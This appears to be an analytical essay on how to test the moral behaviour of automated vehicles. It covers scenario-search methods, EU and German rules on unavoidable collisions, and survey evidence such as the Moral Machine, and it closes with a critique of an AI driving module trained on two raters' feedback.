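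Braking does not always help much, though. Keeling repeats an example based on one of Goodall's, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. If the car swerves, it hits the side of the bridge. If it brakes, it still collides with the bus, and braking does little to reduce the harm because much of the danger comes from the speed of the bus.

Krügel and Uhl argue that "hitting the brakes" also cannot remove the ethical questions raised by ordinary driving, because cars already distribute risk between road users. For example, a car that has kept to the left to give a cyclist room may be in line with a pedestrian who steps off the opposite kerb. Braking in a straight line then endangers the pedestrian because of a choice the car made several seconds earlier.

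### Behaviour that nobody chose

A car will do something in an unavoidable collision even if its engineers never considered one. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives the example of responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping a certain distance around the car. There would be no collisions if everyone followed these rules, but they do not explicitly cover a collision that has become unavoidable.

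When a collision is unavoidable, a planner that scores every trajectory will choose one without any special rule for dilemmas, and a simple instruction to brake may be good enough. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) therefore goes too far when it concludes that engineers must include decision rules for such situations even if they never arise.

The argument works better as a reason to test. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that a system trained on driving data may have had too few examples of crashes to respond well to one. Nobody has written down what such a system will do, but a tester can find out by running the scenario.

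Keeling defends dilemmas in another way, as a means of working out which considerations matter. A simplified moral case can be useful even though no car will ever meet it, just as the ideal gas law is useful to physicists even though no gas is ideal. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is sliding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, it matters whether the car causes harm or allows it, as well as how much harm results.

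Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments, which are artificial for a good reason. The original trolley problem was to explain why people judge two similar cases differently, and the artificial setting makes it easier to see which difference between the cases explains the judgments.

These arguments answer the complaint that dilemmas are contrived, but they don't show that anyone needs to simulate them. A tester can check the oracle, the rule that scores the car's behaviour, by applying it to the motorcyclist case on paper. If the rule counts only total harm, it passes a car that rams the motorcyclist and fails one that brakes, and anyone who agrees with Keeling will want to change it.

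### Searching for violations and for conflicts

Akintunde and colleagues propose a search method that generates scenarios for both uses. A program runs scenarios, scores the results, alters the more promising ones and tries again. The search can have either of two goals.

One aim of testing is to reveal violations as clearly and quickly as possible. The best scenarios for this are ones where the right action scores much higher than the wrong one. If an ambulance is approaching and there is an empty lay-by beside the car, giving way has no downside. Under the values used earlier, a car that blocks the ambulance scores −1 when it could have scored 0, so it clearly fails.

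The other goal is to put the car in a dilemma, where its options have similar moral value. The case where giving way damages two parked cars is an example, because the summed values tie and the oracle passes the car whatever it does. The run gives little evidence about the car but is a good check on the values.

To find conflicts, the program first measures how close each run came to each morally significant action. It then looks for scenarios that come close to several at once. Akintunde and colleagues suggest many-objective search algorithms, which keep the scores separate instead of adding them up. One of these, NSGA-II, favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on every measure. The made-up results below show the idea with two measures:

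| Scenario | Closest distance to a pedestrian | Closest distance to a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 3.0 m |
| B | 2.5 m | 0.3 m |
| C | 0.5 m | 0.6 m |
| D | 0.9 m | 0.8 m |

The algorithm would rank D below C, which is closer on both measures. It would keep A, B and C, although A and B each bring the car close to only one thing. A tester looking for conflicts would then have to pick out C. Even C may only show a narrow street that the car can drive through safely, so the tester must also check that the car had no way to avoid both.

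A search can find hundreds of versions of the same problem, so Akintunde and colleagues also want diversity and coverage. They suggest measuring coverage by the combinations of actions tested. Four actions (blocking the ambulance, damaging a car, hitting the kerb and hitting a person) make six possible pairs. If every test is a choice between blocking the ambulance and one other action, the suite covers only three of those pairs. It doesn't test, for example, whether the car hits the kerb or a person when those are the options.

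To assess diversity, they propose a statistical test of how evenly the scenarios are spread. One way to measure evenness is to square each category's share of the scenarios and add up the results. If 60 scenarios are spread evenly over the six pairs, the sum is about 0.17, the lowest possible value. If 50 concern the same pair and the other five pairs have two each, the sum is about 0.70.

Akintunde and colleagues present this as an initial proposal and report no searches. Their hardest problem may be finding scores that can guide a search. A search for collisions can track the shrinking distance between two vehicles, but a moral value such as −1 changes only when the car does something different, so the program has little indication of which alterations are helping.

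### Generators built for safety testing

Safety researchers have made more progress with generating collisions. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester choose the type of collision and the time until it happens. The five types include rear-end crashes and collisions between vehicles travelling in opposite directions.

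The method works backwards from the impact. To build their training data, Chen and colleagues took recordings of ordinary driving and chose a moment a few seconds ahead. They worked out where another vehicle would have to be at that moment to hit the ego vehicle in the required way. They then calculated a smooth path to that point from the other vehicle's real position, and discarded any path that left the road or hit anyone else. This produced 8,586 collisions, with 4.5 to 9 seconds until impact. A model trained on them predicts the positions at impact in new scenes. It produced a collision in 81% of attempts, compared with 25% for the best of three alternatives.

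The tester can control how and when the vehicles collide, but not who is at risk. Each scenario has one attacking vehicle and no alternative victim. The backward method could still suit moral testing. A tester could specify two outcomes, such as the car going straight and hitting an adult or steering left and hitting a child, and then work backwards to a starting point from which both are possible.

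*Teach-to-Crash* uses two language models to search for collisions. One writes scenarios in batches of ten, each with two other vehicles on a multi-lane road in the CARLA simulator. The other, a more capable model, gives advice when the search stalls. About 91% of its scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm, and 64% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback.

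The developers prefer avoidable collisions, because a crash that the car could have prevented is more likely to reveal a fault that engineers can fix. Their check of the last 2 seconds before impact counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car has at least 5 metres of space to the side, or more clear road ahead than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 100 km/h, v is 27.8, so the car needs about 61 metres.

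Suppose a car comes round a bend at 100 km/h and a woman is standing 40 metres ahead, with a girl beside her in the lane to the left and a wall on the right. If the car brakes at once at 8 metres per second squared and keeps straight, it hits the woman at about 41 km/h. It never has enough clear road to meet the rule or a 5-metre space to move into, so the collision counts as unavoidable and adds nothing to the scenario's usefulness score. But a moral tester would want to keep this scenario, because at that speed and distance the car can swerve but not stop, so it could hit either person.

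The search is likely to move away from such cases because the first model is instructed to prefer avoidable collisions. The search still produced many unavoidable ones, about 2,400 of the 4,093 collisions in the faster of two setups. In one example of the second model's advice, one vehicle closes in from the front while the other blocks the car's escape to the side. Replacing the two vehicles with two different people could create a moral dilemma.

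A moral tester could not simply reuse the avoidability label, because it depends heavily on speed. With the 2-second window, a car driving steadily towards a stationary obstacle can meet the braking condition only below about 91 km/h, and the window was already too short for the VTD demonstration. The car's target speed was about 97 km/h in one setup and 77 km/h in the other. At the lower speed, the avoidable share rose from 40% to 80% for *Teach-to-Crash* and from 24% to 79% for ChatScene. The window may explain part of these increases, but probably not all, because the other vehicles were moving and PAFOT's share stayed at 31%.

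The rule can also wrongly classify an unavoidable collision as avoidable. If a pedestrian steps out one second before impact, the road was clear a second earlier, so the collision counts as avoidable even if no car could have stopped. The developers suggest reachability analysis, which calculates every position a vehicle could reach, as future work. Moral testers would need it more than safety testers do, because they have to know which people the car could have hit as well as whether it could have missed everyone.

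### What makes a moral scenario informative

The car must have at least two feasible manoeuvres. In the bend example, a run with scripted steering would confirm that the car can reach both lanes.

The manoeuvres must also affect different people, or affect them to different degrees. If the woman and the girl were replaced by two identical adults, the result would show only which way the car tends to steer, though that test is still worth running as a control.

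The tester needs to confirm from the car's records that it detected both people while it could still act. In this case, the car could reach the next lane only if it was at least about 26 metres away. A car that is 40 metres away and has not yet braked reaches that point in about half a second. If it first detected the girl at 20 metres, the run is evidence about its detector, not about how its planner weighs one person against another.

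Finally, the tester must counterbalance the positions. Besides swapping the woman and the girl, they should mirror the whole scene so that the free lane is on the right, which makes four versions.

A moral scenario does not need a certain collision. A car overtaking a cyclist as a motorcycle approaches, for example, can shift risk between the two riders without hitting either. *More Than Trolleys* (Goodall, 2019) describes other plausible situations in which safety, mobility and legality conflict and the car has to weigh them against each other. Such scenarios avoid the objection that unavoidable collisions are rare, and they are better assessed by measuring risk than by recording who was hit. They also avoid two-option dilemmas, which, according to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, give people unrealistic expectations of automated vehicles.

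### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Counting real choices would help most in establishing how rare they are. Researchers could take sensor recordings from crashes and near misses and calculate every manoeuvre that the vehicle's grip allowed from the moment the danger became detectable. A case would count as a choice if every manoeuvre hit someone but not all of them hit the same people. Manufacturers have the recordings, so regulators would probably have to require them to share the data. Researchers should report the rate per billion kilometres for each type of road, because the calculation above suggests that choices cluster on faster roads.

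The rarity of unavoidable collisions matters less if a system's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour in other situations. Researchers could check this by testing a dozen driving systems to see whether those that favour adults over children in unavoidable collisions also leave children less room in ordinary traffic. *ScenicRules* gives some reason to doubt such a link. The agent that did better in common scenarios did worse in near-accidents, although Chang and colleagues compared only two agents and did not test for bias.

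It would also help to know whether current systems behave differently depending on who is in front of them. If a system brakes in a straight line in thousands of counterbalanced runs, whoever is ahead, a tester could rerun just a few dilemmas after each software update and spend the rest of the time on ordinary driving. If its path changes when a child and an adult swap places, the manufacturer should have to explain why, even if the situation rarely arises on the road.

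## What laws and official ethics codes settle

Testers need a standard for judging results, whichever scenarios they choose. Legislators have more authority than engineers to set one, and some have already made rules about whom an automated vehicle may put at risk. If those rules were precise enough, testers could leave the ethics to lawmakers and check only for compliance.

The European Commission included three such rules in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. They are in the part of Annex II that covers emergencies:

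- Personal characteristics: when every option puts someone's life at risk, the system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
- People outside the vehicle: the system must not subordinate the protection of their lives to that of the people inside.
- Vulnerability: the strategy for avoiding a collision, or making it less severe, should take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are.

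The first two are mandatory. The vulnerability clause uses "should" instead of "shall", so an authority might still approve a system that ignored it.

These rules affect few vehicles so far. The EU approves most fully automated vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year per type. With its March 2026 amendment, the European Commission prepared to lift that limit for automated valet parking but left Annex II unchanged.

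### Turning the clauses into tests

Tang and colleagues' equal-treatment comparison, in which an adult and a child swap places, suits the ban on weighting. But the ban is narrower than their formula because it applies only when the risk to life is unavoidable. A car that leaves extra room for a child at the kerb violates the formula but not the ban.

The regulation defines 35 terms, but not "personal characteristics". Gender and skin colour surely count. Crossing on red is probably conduct rather than a characteristic, and wearing a cycle helmet could be either.

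It is also unclear whether "provide for" refers to the system's design or to its effects. A car whose detector often misses children may hit more of them, even though nobody gave children a lower weight. If the clause covers only design, that car complies, and a behavioural test alone cannot prove a breach.

Some of that evidence should be in the manufacturer's documentation, which must list every input variable and describe how each one affects the system. If the list includes pedestrians' estimated age, the authority can ask what the planner does with it. This check works less well for a neural network that converts camera images directly into steering commands, because the network could respond to age without having a variable for it.

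To test the clause on people outside the vehicle, a tester needs scenarios in which protecting them puts the passengers at risk. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane and hit a pedestrian, or steer into a wall, which gives the passenger a 2% chance of death. The tester varies the pedestrian's chance of death by changing how far away the pedestrian is, and finds the point at which the car starts to choose the wall. If the car does so only when the pedestrian's risk exceeds 6%, it is treating the passenger's life as three times as important as the pedestrian's, and should fail. A car that switches at 1% favours the pedestrian, but it passes because the clause forbids only bias towards passengers.

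The same scenario with nobody on board makes a good control. The car should then always choose the wall, since Annex II gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If it hits the pedestrian anyway, it may be unable to reach the wall, and the other runs are not evidence of how it prioritises passengers.

The clause does not address how many people are at risk on each side. If a car protects its four passengers at the expense of one pedestrian, it may be following a rule that favours passengers or one that saves the most lives.

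The regulation's figures are also hard to reconcile with this clause. The formula for excusable crashes assumes gentler braking when passengers are standing and another vehicle cuts in. Suppose a moped pulls in 12 metres ahead of a shuttle that is travelling 30 km/h faster. If the shuttle's passengers are belted, it must avoid a crash whenever the gap is more than about 8 metres, so it must avoid this one. With standing passengers the limit is about 16 metres, so the formula excuses the shuttle for hitting the moped rider. That may be fair if hard braking could kill someone on board, but the formula applies even if hard braking would probably cause only a few bruises. However, the formula sets only a minimum, so an authority could rely on the clause to demand harder braking.

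Unlike an equal-treatment test, a test of the vulnerability clause should check that the automated vehicle's behaviour changes. The tester could replace a car in the next lane with a cyclist at the same position and speed, and check whether the automated vehicle becomes less likely to steer that way. The clause does not specify how large the change should be.

### Can age count as vulnerability?

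The ban on weighting and the vulnerability clause can conflict. In an invented example, a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the impact would have a 5% chance of killing a 30-year-old or a 20% chance of killing an 80-year-old. Steering towards the younger person would take account of vulnerability and minimise risks to occupants and other road users, as Annex II also requires, but the car would be choosing between the pedestrians by age.

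The clauses are consistent if vulnerability refers to types of road user. Annex II gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. On this reading, a car may favour a cyclist over the occupants of another car, but must treat the two pedestrians alike. If the car is equally likely to hit either pedestrian, the chance of a death rises to 12.5%, from 5% if it always hits the younger one.

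Wheelchair users are harder to classify. Annex II lists them alongside cyclists and pedestrians as a type of road user, but a wheelchair is usually also a sign of disability. If a car spares a wheelchair user and hits someone on foot, a lawyer could argue either that it protected a vulnerable type of road user or that it weighted people by a personal characteristic.

Age causes less trouble in ordinary driving because the ban does not apply there. For valet parking, Annex III calls for special attention to children and prams. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published guidance on the regulation. This guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), suggests that a vehicle should slow down near a school because children may move unpredictably. A tester therefore has no legal reason to fail a car for being more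 careful around children.

### Do the official tests cover these clauses?

Annex III allows the approval authority to test any requirement in Annex II. It also says the tests "shall confirm the minimum performance requirements" of Annex II, which, read literally, include the moral clauses.

But none of the compulsory scenarios sets one person's safety against another's. In some, a single pedestrian or cyclist stands in the lane or crosses it. Two have several obstacles, but in a row, so the car doesn't have to choose between them. The cut-in tests must include some collisions the car cannot avoid, but those test how it responds to one other road user.

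The regulation's rules on mitigation leave the same gap. When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. In several other emergencies, the car may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing the harm only if the manufacturer shows that this makes occupants and other road users safer. That condition works well for braking, which usually helps everyone, but it gives no clear answer when a swerve would help the passengers and endanger a cyclist.

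Even the ordinary pedestrian tests may leave out some vulnerable people. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. That is walking pace, and a child running into the road will often be faster. Above that speed, the regulation allows for the possibility that the car may not avoid a collision.

The 2026 amendment added separate tests for valet parking, where a car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people in its path. In one test, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" in positions such as behind a curve or on a ramp. The European Commission defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify it. If a system cannot detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify something larger, and the test would not reveal the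 failure. The authority can prevent this by requiring additional scenarios.

The official guidance does not help with the moral clauses. Ciuffo and colleagues state that they include no guidance on the emergency requirements, and Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) repeat this in an addendum on testing. According to this addendum, the authority must conduct some physical tests but can decide how many and which ones, and its main role is to check the manufacturer's evidence. Another addendum covers safety management and remote management.

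Under the 2024 guidance, the manufacturer estimates the risk that remains in each scenario where a collision is unavoidable, adds up these risks and compares the total with a threshold. A car that always protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians could meet that threshold. Ciuffo and colleagues also recognise that the right response in some critical scenarios is too hard to describe for a simple pass-or-fail test, and suggest a weighted overall analysis.

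An authority already has the powers it needs to test the clauses, though nothing obliges it to do so. It can request additional scenarios, place adult and child dummies side by side on a track, and use simulation for situations that are difficult to stage. The regulation requires that a simulator with random elements also be able to repeat a run exactly, which would help the authority confirm a suspected violation.

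### The UN rules and ISO 39003

UN Regulation 185 will apply more widely if it enters into force in early 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two light-vehicle categories. In Sidley's account of the January 2026 draft of the related global technical regulation, the closest match to the EU clauses is a requirement to aim to make an unavoidable collision less severe. This requirement is much weaker because it does not ban weighting people by personal characteristics or putting passengers first.

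"Severe" can also mean different things. A 1,500 kg car that hits a solid wall at 50 km/h slows by 50 km/h, but it slows by little more than 2 km/h if it hits a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed. The second collision would seem much milder if a tester measured severity by the shock to the vehicle, although the pedestrian might die. Testers therefore have to measure severity by the injuries to everyone involved.

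Official guidance could settle such questions. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) adds explanations and examples to the text of the rules and covers performance in critical situations. The experts presented a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

*Road traffic safety (RTS)* (ISO, 2023), also known as ISO 39003, is an international standard on the ethics of automated vehicles. It lists matters for designers to consider, including unavoidable collisions and giving way to emergency vehicles, but its scope expressly excludes requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions. Companies can certify themselves against it, and may replace its recommended values and principles with others. A certificate would therefore be evidence that a company had thought about a problem, but not that its car behaved well.

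The standard applies only to "level 5" vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could. Today's robotaxis work only in certain areas and conditions, so it does not cover them.

The ISO document contains one idea that a tester could use, the "driving action policy", which is a statement that must be true before the vehicle takes an action. For overtaking a cyclist, the statement might be "there will be at least 1.5 metres between us throughout". A tester could check each recorded overtake against it. ISO provides the format, but the manufacturer or regulator would have to set the distance.

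### The German code and the fewest-casualties test

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of experts appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules in 2017. The rules are not law, but several deal with unavoidable accidents.

One German rule gives human life the highest priority, so a system must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. This supports Tang and colleagues' animal principle but is stricter than their formula. A car that hits a person in 40% of runs and a boar in 60% satisfies the formula, but under the German rule it should hit the boar every time it can do so without injuring its passengers.

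Another rule prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. That is more specific than the EU clause. It would rule out favouring the 80-year-old for being frail, because frailty is part of physical constitution.

The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, that is, accepting one person's death in order to save others. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

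The fewest-casualties formula has no such limits. Suppose three people are in the road ahead and one is on the pavement, and the car can only stay in its lane or swerve onto the pavement. The formula allows at most one casualty, so the car passes only if it swerves and hits the bystander. The German code forbids that swerve, so a car that complied with the code would fail the formula.

The two are closer when everyone is already in danger, such as when a car is skidding towards four people and can still steer enough to hit one of them instead of the other three. In its commentary, the commission thought it reasonable in such cases to save as many people as possible, but its members did not fully agree.

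The code also states that engineers cannot standardise genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, because too much depends on the situation. This rules out a fixed answer to each dilemma, but a tester can still look for a pattern. Suppose a car has to hit either an adult or a child in 40 runs, with their positions balanced. The code can't be used to judge any single run. But if the car hits the child 32 times, the tester has good reason to suspect a forbidden distinction, because a car equally likely to hit either would hit the child that often less than once in 10,000 such experiments.

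In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), independent experts advising the European Commission doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They would accept the car's behaviour if it resulted from distributing risk on every journey in a way that aimed to improve safety and equality between types of road user. They also recommended that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, and said that vehicles may need to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them equal protection.

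This advice supports measuring risk separately for each group, and it would count against the hypothetical fleet B, which killed 50% more pedestrians than human drivers would have.

### Which verdicts do the texts support?

The table shows how the EU regulation and the German code apply to some of the cases discussed so far, assuming that the car could have taken the other option.

| What the car does | EU regulation | German code |
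|---|---|---|
| Hits a person to spare an animal | Fail | Fail |
| Hits children more often than adults when they swap places | Fail if designed in, otherwise unclear | Fail if designed in, otherwise unclear |
| Puts a pedestrian at greater risk to spare a passenger a smaller one | Fail | Probably fail |
| Swerves into one bystander to save three people in the road | Unclear | Fail |
| Hits someone crossing on red to spare someone crossing on green | Unclear | Unclear |
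| Passes a cyclist at 60 centimetres | Depends on national traffic law | No specific rule |

In the bystander case, the EU regulation could be read as favouring the swerve. It requires the system to minimise risks to road users, and its ban on weighing people by personal characteristics does not cover how many people are at risk. A car designed to follow that reading would break the German code, so a tester would have to state which text they used to judge the car.

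Neither text clearly supports Tang and colleagues' traffic-law principle. A person who crosses on red has helped create the danger, so the German commission might not regard them as uninvolved, but that would not necessarily mean the car may steer towards them. The EU regulation requires the car itself to obey traffic law, but does not reduce protection for people who break it.

Law is most useful for ordinary driving, where it sometimes sets a numerical limit. The EU regulation requires automated vehicles to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users, without giving a figure, and to follow the traffic rules of the country. In Germany, drivers must normally leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. A car that passes a cyclist at 60 centimetres therefore fails there, even if nobody is hurt, and the tester doesn't need a theory of fairness to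 reach that verdict.

However, a minimum passing distance cannot settle every overtake. Suppose a car in town can give a cyclist either 1.6 metres or 2 metres, but the extra space would bring it closer to an oncoming motorcycle. Both positions may be legal, in which case the tester has to decide how much additional risk to the motorcyclist is acceptable to give the cyclist more room.

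## Whether public judgement can decide if a test is passed

Where the law leaves such questions open, a tester could ask the public. If nearly everyone would rather a car hit a boar than a person, a car that hit the person instead would fail the test. Tang and colleagues already use public judgement indirectly, because they drew their principles partly from experiments in which people chose whom a car should spare.

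There are good reasons to consult the public. Everyone who uses a road bears some of the risk, so they have some claim to a say in how cars distribute it. Surveys also produce numbers, which an oracle needs. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on the right behaviour, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. But Awad and colleagues also write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main authority on policy.

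### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and choose what it should do. In one example, the brakes have failed, and the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

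Each session showed the user 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 consisted of two on each of six attributes: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The program also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine attributes allow about 26 million different dilemmas.

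Because several attributes vary at once, a single answer doesn't show what the user cared about. Awad and colleagues therefore calculated an average effect for each attribute. For age, the probability that users spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older one, averaged over the other attributes, was 0.49. Since the car always spares one group, users chose the younger group roughly three times in four.

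Users most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally, and only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course. About 490,000 users also answered questions about themselves, and dividing them by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

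Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young than the other two. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for people over pets and a stronger one for women. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a strong preference for saving the many was much more common in the Western cluster.

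A tester could use a separate oracle in each region, much as countries have separate traffic laws, but some of the regional differences seem to reflect local conditions that few people would defend. For example, users in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. If the oracle were based on their answers, a car that hit homeless people would be more likely to pass the test in the places where poor people already fare worst.

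### What the dilemmas leave out

Users of the Moral Machine know who everyone is and that one group will certainly die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic. A real car might face a 60% chance of killing an adult if it brakes in its lane and a 20% chance of killing a child if it swerves. A general preference for the young doesn't settle that case, because it doesn't indicate how much extra risk people would accept for the adult.

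*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites evidence that people prefer a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when another action would produce a better outcome overall. The car in the brake-failure example can't make that stop, so the weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine may not apply to a car with working brakes.

The users selected themselves, since they had to find the website and want to answer. Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars. Reweighting the data to match national populations gave some reassurance, but it can only correct for characteristics the researchers recorded. With millions of answers the random error is tiny, which can make the averages look more trustworthy than they are. Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't reveal whether people who rarely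 use the internet think differently.

People also answer differently when they imagine themselves in the accident. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked participants to decide as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The preferred action depended strongly on the role, and people tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives. This tendency weakened as the number of lives at stake rose. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* covers seven studies and more than 12,000 decisions in the United States and Denmark. Answers in these studies also depended on perspective, and on whether people decided intuitively or after deliberation.

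What people want to buy also differs from what they judge to be right. *Ethical dilemma on four wheels* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports a survey in which 50% said they would be likely to buy a car that put its passengers first, and 19% a car that aimed to save the most lives. If a law required cars to save the most lives, 21% said they would buy an automated car, compared with 59% without such a law. A tester who treated buying intentions as the public's moral standard could pass cars that put passengers first, which EU law forbids.

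Even if people consistently prefer an outcome, it may not be permissible to bring it about. Someone may hope that a child survives an accident without thinking that a car may steer towards an old man to save her. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* compared the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine users with several ethical theories. It left out gender, fitness and social status because the theories did not distinguish between people on those grounds. Yet all three affected users' choices, so the averages include preferences that none of those theories would justify.

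### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine has no option for treating both sets of potential victims equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affects the results. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The second could also choose a car that treats men and women equally.

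When people had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose to treat both equally did so. A tester who saw only the first figure could reasonably think that the public wanted cars to favour women, and would then fail a car for treating both equally, as nearly everyone in the second group wanted.

In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mention killing, while "treat equally" sounds harmless. Few people would find the same policy attractive, they argued, if it were worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it: 92.6% for gender, 88.8% for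 fitness and 84.7% for social status. But for half of the questions, support for equality was between 16 and 27 percentage points lower than with the first wording.

The reply also reports unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, users could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Answers from 585,531 users still strongly favoured the young, but the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment.

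The sliders also have a weakness, because each started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, and people often leave such a setting near where they find it. Only about a third of users moved at least one slider. The pattern was similar among those who moved the slider in question, but they too had started from the estimate.

| Choice | Moral Machine dilemmas | Sliders | Bigman and Gray |
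|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | Strongly favour more | Strongly favour more | Save more |
| Young or old | Strongly favour the young | Strongly favour the young | Treat equally (about 80%) |
| Women or men | Weakly favour women | Treat equally | Treat equally (97.9%) |
| High or low social status | Favour high status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Favour legal | Strongly favour legal | Depends on the wording |

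Only the preference for saving more lives appears with all three methods. On gender and status, people chose equality whenever the method allowed it, which supports Tang and colleagues' equal-treatment principle. Age remains unsettled because the dilemmas and sliders support a car that spares children at the expense of older people, while Bigman and Gray's results and the German ban on weighing personal features count against it. Tang and colleagues list age as a protected trait, so they reject one of the Moral Machine's strongest preferences while keeping two others, for people over animals and for more lives over fewer. The survey data can't justify that choice, though it may be right.

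### What did the 86% prefer?

In the survey that Tang and colleagues cite to support their traffic-law principle, 86% of respondents chose to go straight and hit a girl crossing on red, while 14% chose to swerve and hit an elderly woman crossing on green. At first sight, this suggests that most people think a car should spare whoever is obeying the law.

But going straight also avoids a swerve. Someone who cared only about traffic law and someone who thought a car should never swerve would both have hit the girl. The survey shows that most respondents did not put the girl's youth first, but it can't show which of the other two considerations they followed.

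A second version of the question could separate them. Suppose the elderly woman, still crossing on green, is now straight ahead, and the girl, still on red, is in the next lane. To keep things simple, suppose also that each respondent follows a single rule:

| Respondent's rule | Girl ahead (original) | Woman ahead (new version) |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the person obeying the law | Hits the girl | Hits the girl |
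| Never swerve | Hits the girl | Hits the woman |
| Spare the younger person | Hits the woman | Hits the woman |

The share who hit the girl in the new version would be the share who follow the traffic-law principle. If it were 60%, 26% of respondents would be following the rule against swerving, and the remaining 14% would be sparing the younger person. If it were 10%, the survey would give the traffic-law principle almost no support. Real people weigh several considerations at once, so a proper study would need more versions, including some with two people of the same age.

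The Moral Machine varied legality and swerving independently, and legality had the larger effect. This suggests the law probably did influence many of the 86%, but it doesn't show that the principle has the wide support Tang and colleagues want. In Bigman and Gray's second study, only 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law, so an oracle based on the principle would contradict nearly half of the participants.

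### Training a judge on two people's answers

Because people are slow to judge large numbers of scenarios, several researchers have trained or tested software that could stand in for them.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) describes a module that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision. It can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, using a codebook of rules that also gives the correct action under an ethical theory. In the utilitarian version, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians.

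The human feedback came from two people recruited from a college population, neither of whom had studied the ethical theories involved. They compared pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to give each trajectory a score R that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. A tester could use such a model directly as an oracle. Mbrice and colleagues used the model to train the driving module, weighting its scores at 0.7 and a fixed set of safety rewards at 0.3.

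The trained module chose the utilitarian action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the team removed the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the module faithfully learned this preference.

I think a fault in training is at least as likely. The module swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. Raters who disliked swerving had no obvious reason to object to only one direction. The codebook also counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would have matched the utilitarian answer. Always swerving left would have been correct in 50% of all the scenarios, a higher rate than the trained module achieved in the test.

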